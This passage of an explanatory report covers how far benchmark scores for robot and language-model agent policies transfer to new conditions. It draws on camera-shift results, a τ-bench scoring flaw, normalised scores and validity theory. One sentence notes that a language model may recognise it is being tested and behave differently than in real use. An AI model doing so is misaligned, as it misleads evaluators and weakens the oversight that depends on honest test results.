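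*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that moving only the camera cut a policy's success rate on LIBERO tests from 91.1% to 16.8%. The policy had been trained only with the standard camera. In the hardest of three groups of camera positions, it succeeded in 1.1% of tests.

Training on data from moved cameras raised success with moved cameras from 16.8% to 74.7%, but success with the standard camera fell to 78.7%. A better method showed the policy the same moment from two viewpoints and trained it to choose the same action for both. The resulting policy succeeded in 94.2% of tests with the standard camera and 87.2% with moved cameras. Showing that it would also cope better with a new starting position would require a separate test.

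### Language-model agents

When a language model acts as the policy, other software supplies its observations, carries out its actions and evaluates the result. Changes to any of this software can alter the score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) studied this using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves shop or airline customers by changing database records. Another language model plays the customer.

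τ-bench's test oracle works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution, but it doesn't undo these changes. This causes no problem for the benchmark's own program, which uses the verdict without reading the database again. But Chen's program scored each run a second time after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's changes. An agent that made no changes and only said goodbye could therefore pass.

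Chen corrected the results by replaying the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database, which lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 34 percentage points and dropped from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus lost 25 points and moved into first, although its lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to be reliable. As with MORLOT's collision sensors, the error was in the set-up around the test and changed the comparison. Scoring the same run twice and checking that the verdict and the database stayed the same would have exposed the error.

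Even with correct scoring, a result from one type of task didn't always hold for another. One agent sometimes stalled, meaning it sent at least five almost empty replies in a row without using a tool. On the shop tasks, it stalled in 6.5% of runs with an English-speaking customer and 13.2% with a Chinese-speaking one. On the airline tasks, it stalled more often in English (9.7%) than in Chinese (4.3%). A developer who tested only the shop tasks might have concluded that Chinese made the agent less reliable.

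Chen also translated parts of the agent's own instructions into Chinese. On the shop tasks, translating only the tool descriptions reduced stalling from 9.8% to 0.6% and raised the success rate by 9.6 percentage points. Chen doesn't treat the size of the effect as settled, because the provider may have changed the model between runs. But this agent's score clearly depends on its documents as well as on the agent itself.

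*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) compares different kinds of agents on 37 small grid games. The same game can appear as a picture, a map made of text characters or a written description, among other forms. The agents include language models, as well as policies trained on pictures with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The best agent depended on the type of task. A small Qwen model with extra training on expert moves led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini led in generalisation, and PPO led in games with several agents.

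The ranking also depended on difficulty. These are the average success rates:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with extra training | 65% | 47% | 37% | 30% |
| PPO | 61% | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 33% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45% | 26% | 11% | 10% |

PPO beat GPT-5 mini on the easy games and lost to it on all the others, even though Berseth trained a separate PPO policy for each game at each level and GPT-5 mini had no training on the games.

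The form of the observations also affected the score. On a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 matches a strong reference policy, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with text maps and 0.181 with written descriptions. Asking it to reason before acting made a larger difference, raising its score on text maps from 0.023 to 0.228. After the extra training, this instruction made almost no difference. Berseth tested only small or inexpensive language models, so these effects may differ in size for the strongest ones.

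A language model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently there than it would in real use.

### A worse policy or a harder environment

A lower score in a new environment doesn't necessarily mean that the policy copes badly with the change. The task may have become harder for any policy. Berseth's scale adjusts for this:

score = (agent's reward − random reward) / (reference reward − random reward)

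Suppose random play earns a reward of 10, the reference policy earns 50 and the agent earns 30. The agent's score is 0.5 because its reward is halfway between the other two. In a harder version, random play still earns 10, the reference policy earns 30 and the agent earns 20. The agent's reward has fallen by a third, but its score is still 0.5. This adjustment is only as good as the reference policy, and Berseth notes that some of the reference policies are not optimal in games that involve chance.

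Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, avoid this problem by starting from the solution. They choose the best possible cost for every state and then construct an environment in which that cost is correct. For example, let s be the distance from a target, and suppose the lowest possible total cost from s should be s². One environment that their formulas give is

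ds/dt = −s/2 + a, with a cost of 2s² + a² per second

where a is the action. To check it, add the cost per second to the rate at which s² changes:

2s² + a² + 2s(−s/2 + a) = (s + a)²

This is never negative, so no policy that brings s to zero can have a total cost below s². It is zero when a = −s, so that action is best. A policy that always chooses a = 0 has a total cost of 2s², twice the minimum. A tester can create many such environments and measure how far a policy is from the best possible result in each.

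Ouerdane and colleagues also warn that a simulator's time step can affect the result. In the example, the best action brings s smoothly towards zero. But if the simulator moves forward in steps of 1.4 seconds and holds the rate of change constant during each step, every step multiplies s by −1.1. The state then swings further from zero with each step, and the best policy appears to fail. They recommend comparing algorithms in environments that use discrete steps from the start.

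These environments suit controlled experiments. They don't show how often a car will meet a pedestrian or what the pedestrian will do, so they can't replace tests in a realistic setting.

### What has to hold before a score supports a decision

Psychologists use validity theory to work out what a test score says about a person. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the basic argument as

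M(F) ∧ A → I

The measurements M of a set of models F support a conclusion I only together with additional assumptions A. A broader conclusion needs more assumptions. These are the steps most relevant to a policy:

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The policy would score about the same on new tests of the same kind | The tests are independent of the policy and of each other, come from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
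| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and distributions, and the score is informative about other measures |
| Conceptualisation | The score describes the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, covers its variety and measures success in a meaningful way |
| Decision | The score justifies a course of action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects |

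Freiesleben and Zezulka present these conditions as sufficient, so weaker ones may be enough in a particular case. They wrote the conditions for models that make predictions, such as image classifiers. For a policy, a test is a whole run. The steps within a run don't count as independent tests, because each step depends on the earlier ones.

Suppose a company wants to take the robot policy that succeeded in 91.1% of the ordinary LIBERO tests and use it in customers' kitchens. Generalisation is the easiest step. It requires enough tests, and the developers must not have used the results to choose between versions of the policy.

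The company can't assume the policy will work for every customer, because the success rate drops to 16.8% when the camera moves, and customers can't all be expected to mount the camera in the same place. The version trained on pairs of viewpoints removes much of this problem, but the company would still need results for new starting positions and layouts.

A test can also define the task or success too narrowly. Moving a bowl to a plate is only a small part of kitchen work, and a test that checks where the bowl ends up may miss a glass that the robot knocked over on the way.

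The decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the improved version kept its 94.2% success rate in a real kitchen, a robot doing 50 tasks a day would fail about three times a day. That might be acceptable if it handled plastic bowls, but not if it carried boiling water.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing a conclusion until the evidence supports it. The original score supports the claim that the policy succeeds about nine times out of ten on LIBERO tasks in this simulator with the standard camera. The company could then decide which further tests would justify a broader claim.

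### Results that do transfer

Models can keep the same ranking on new data even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which researchers recreated the test set of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other studies found similar rankings on quite different image collections. A developer who only wants to choose the best available model may therefore be able to use a benchmark whose scores are too optimistic.

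The evidence for policies is less consistent. In the LIBERO-Plus comparison, OpenVLA did worse than OpenVLA-OFT after every kind of change, usually by a wide margin. But a variant of OpenVLA-OFT scored lower overall than OpenVLA-OFT itself, 55.8% against 69.6%, yet did better from new starting positions. These results and the reversal between PPO and GPT-5 mini suggest that a large lead across many conditions is more likely to carry over than a lead in the overall average.

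Failures with a strong common cause can also transfer. PeVi's violations at 72 km/h or more occurred in both simulators, but the patterns that involved the pedestrian's direction did not. Small differences between simulators are less likely to remove a failure that appears in every test above some threshold.

The type of disturbance made a large difference on the physical car. Failure scores run from 0 for a pass to 15 for a car that leaves the track at the start and doesn't return. For effects that reduce image quality, such as compression, the three networks each averaged 2.3 in simulation, but 3.3, 2.6 and 1.7 on the physical car. For changes in brightness, contrast and colour, Dave-2's average rose from 5.4 in simulation to 11.2 on the physical car. Testers could run a few paired tests for each type of disturbance, then rely on simulation for the types where the results agree.

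*Mind the Gap!* also recommends simulation alone for testing adversarial attacks, which add a pattern to the images to push the steering in one direction. In 36 paired tests, the physical car never did worse than the simulated one, possibly because noise in real images disrupted the pattern. However, the simulated car passed only four of these tests, all with the Chauffeur network. The physical car also passed those four, but four tests of one network are too few to justify skipping the physical check.
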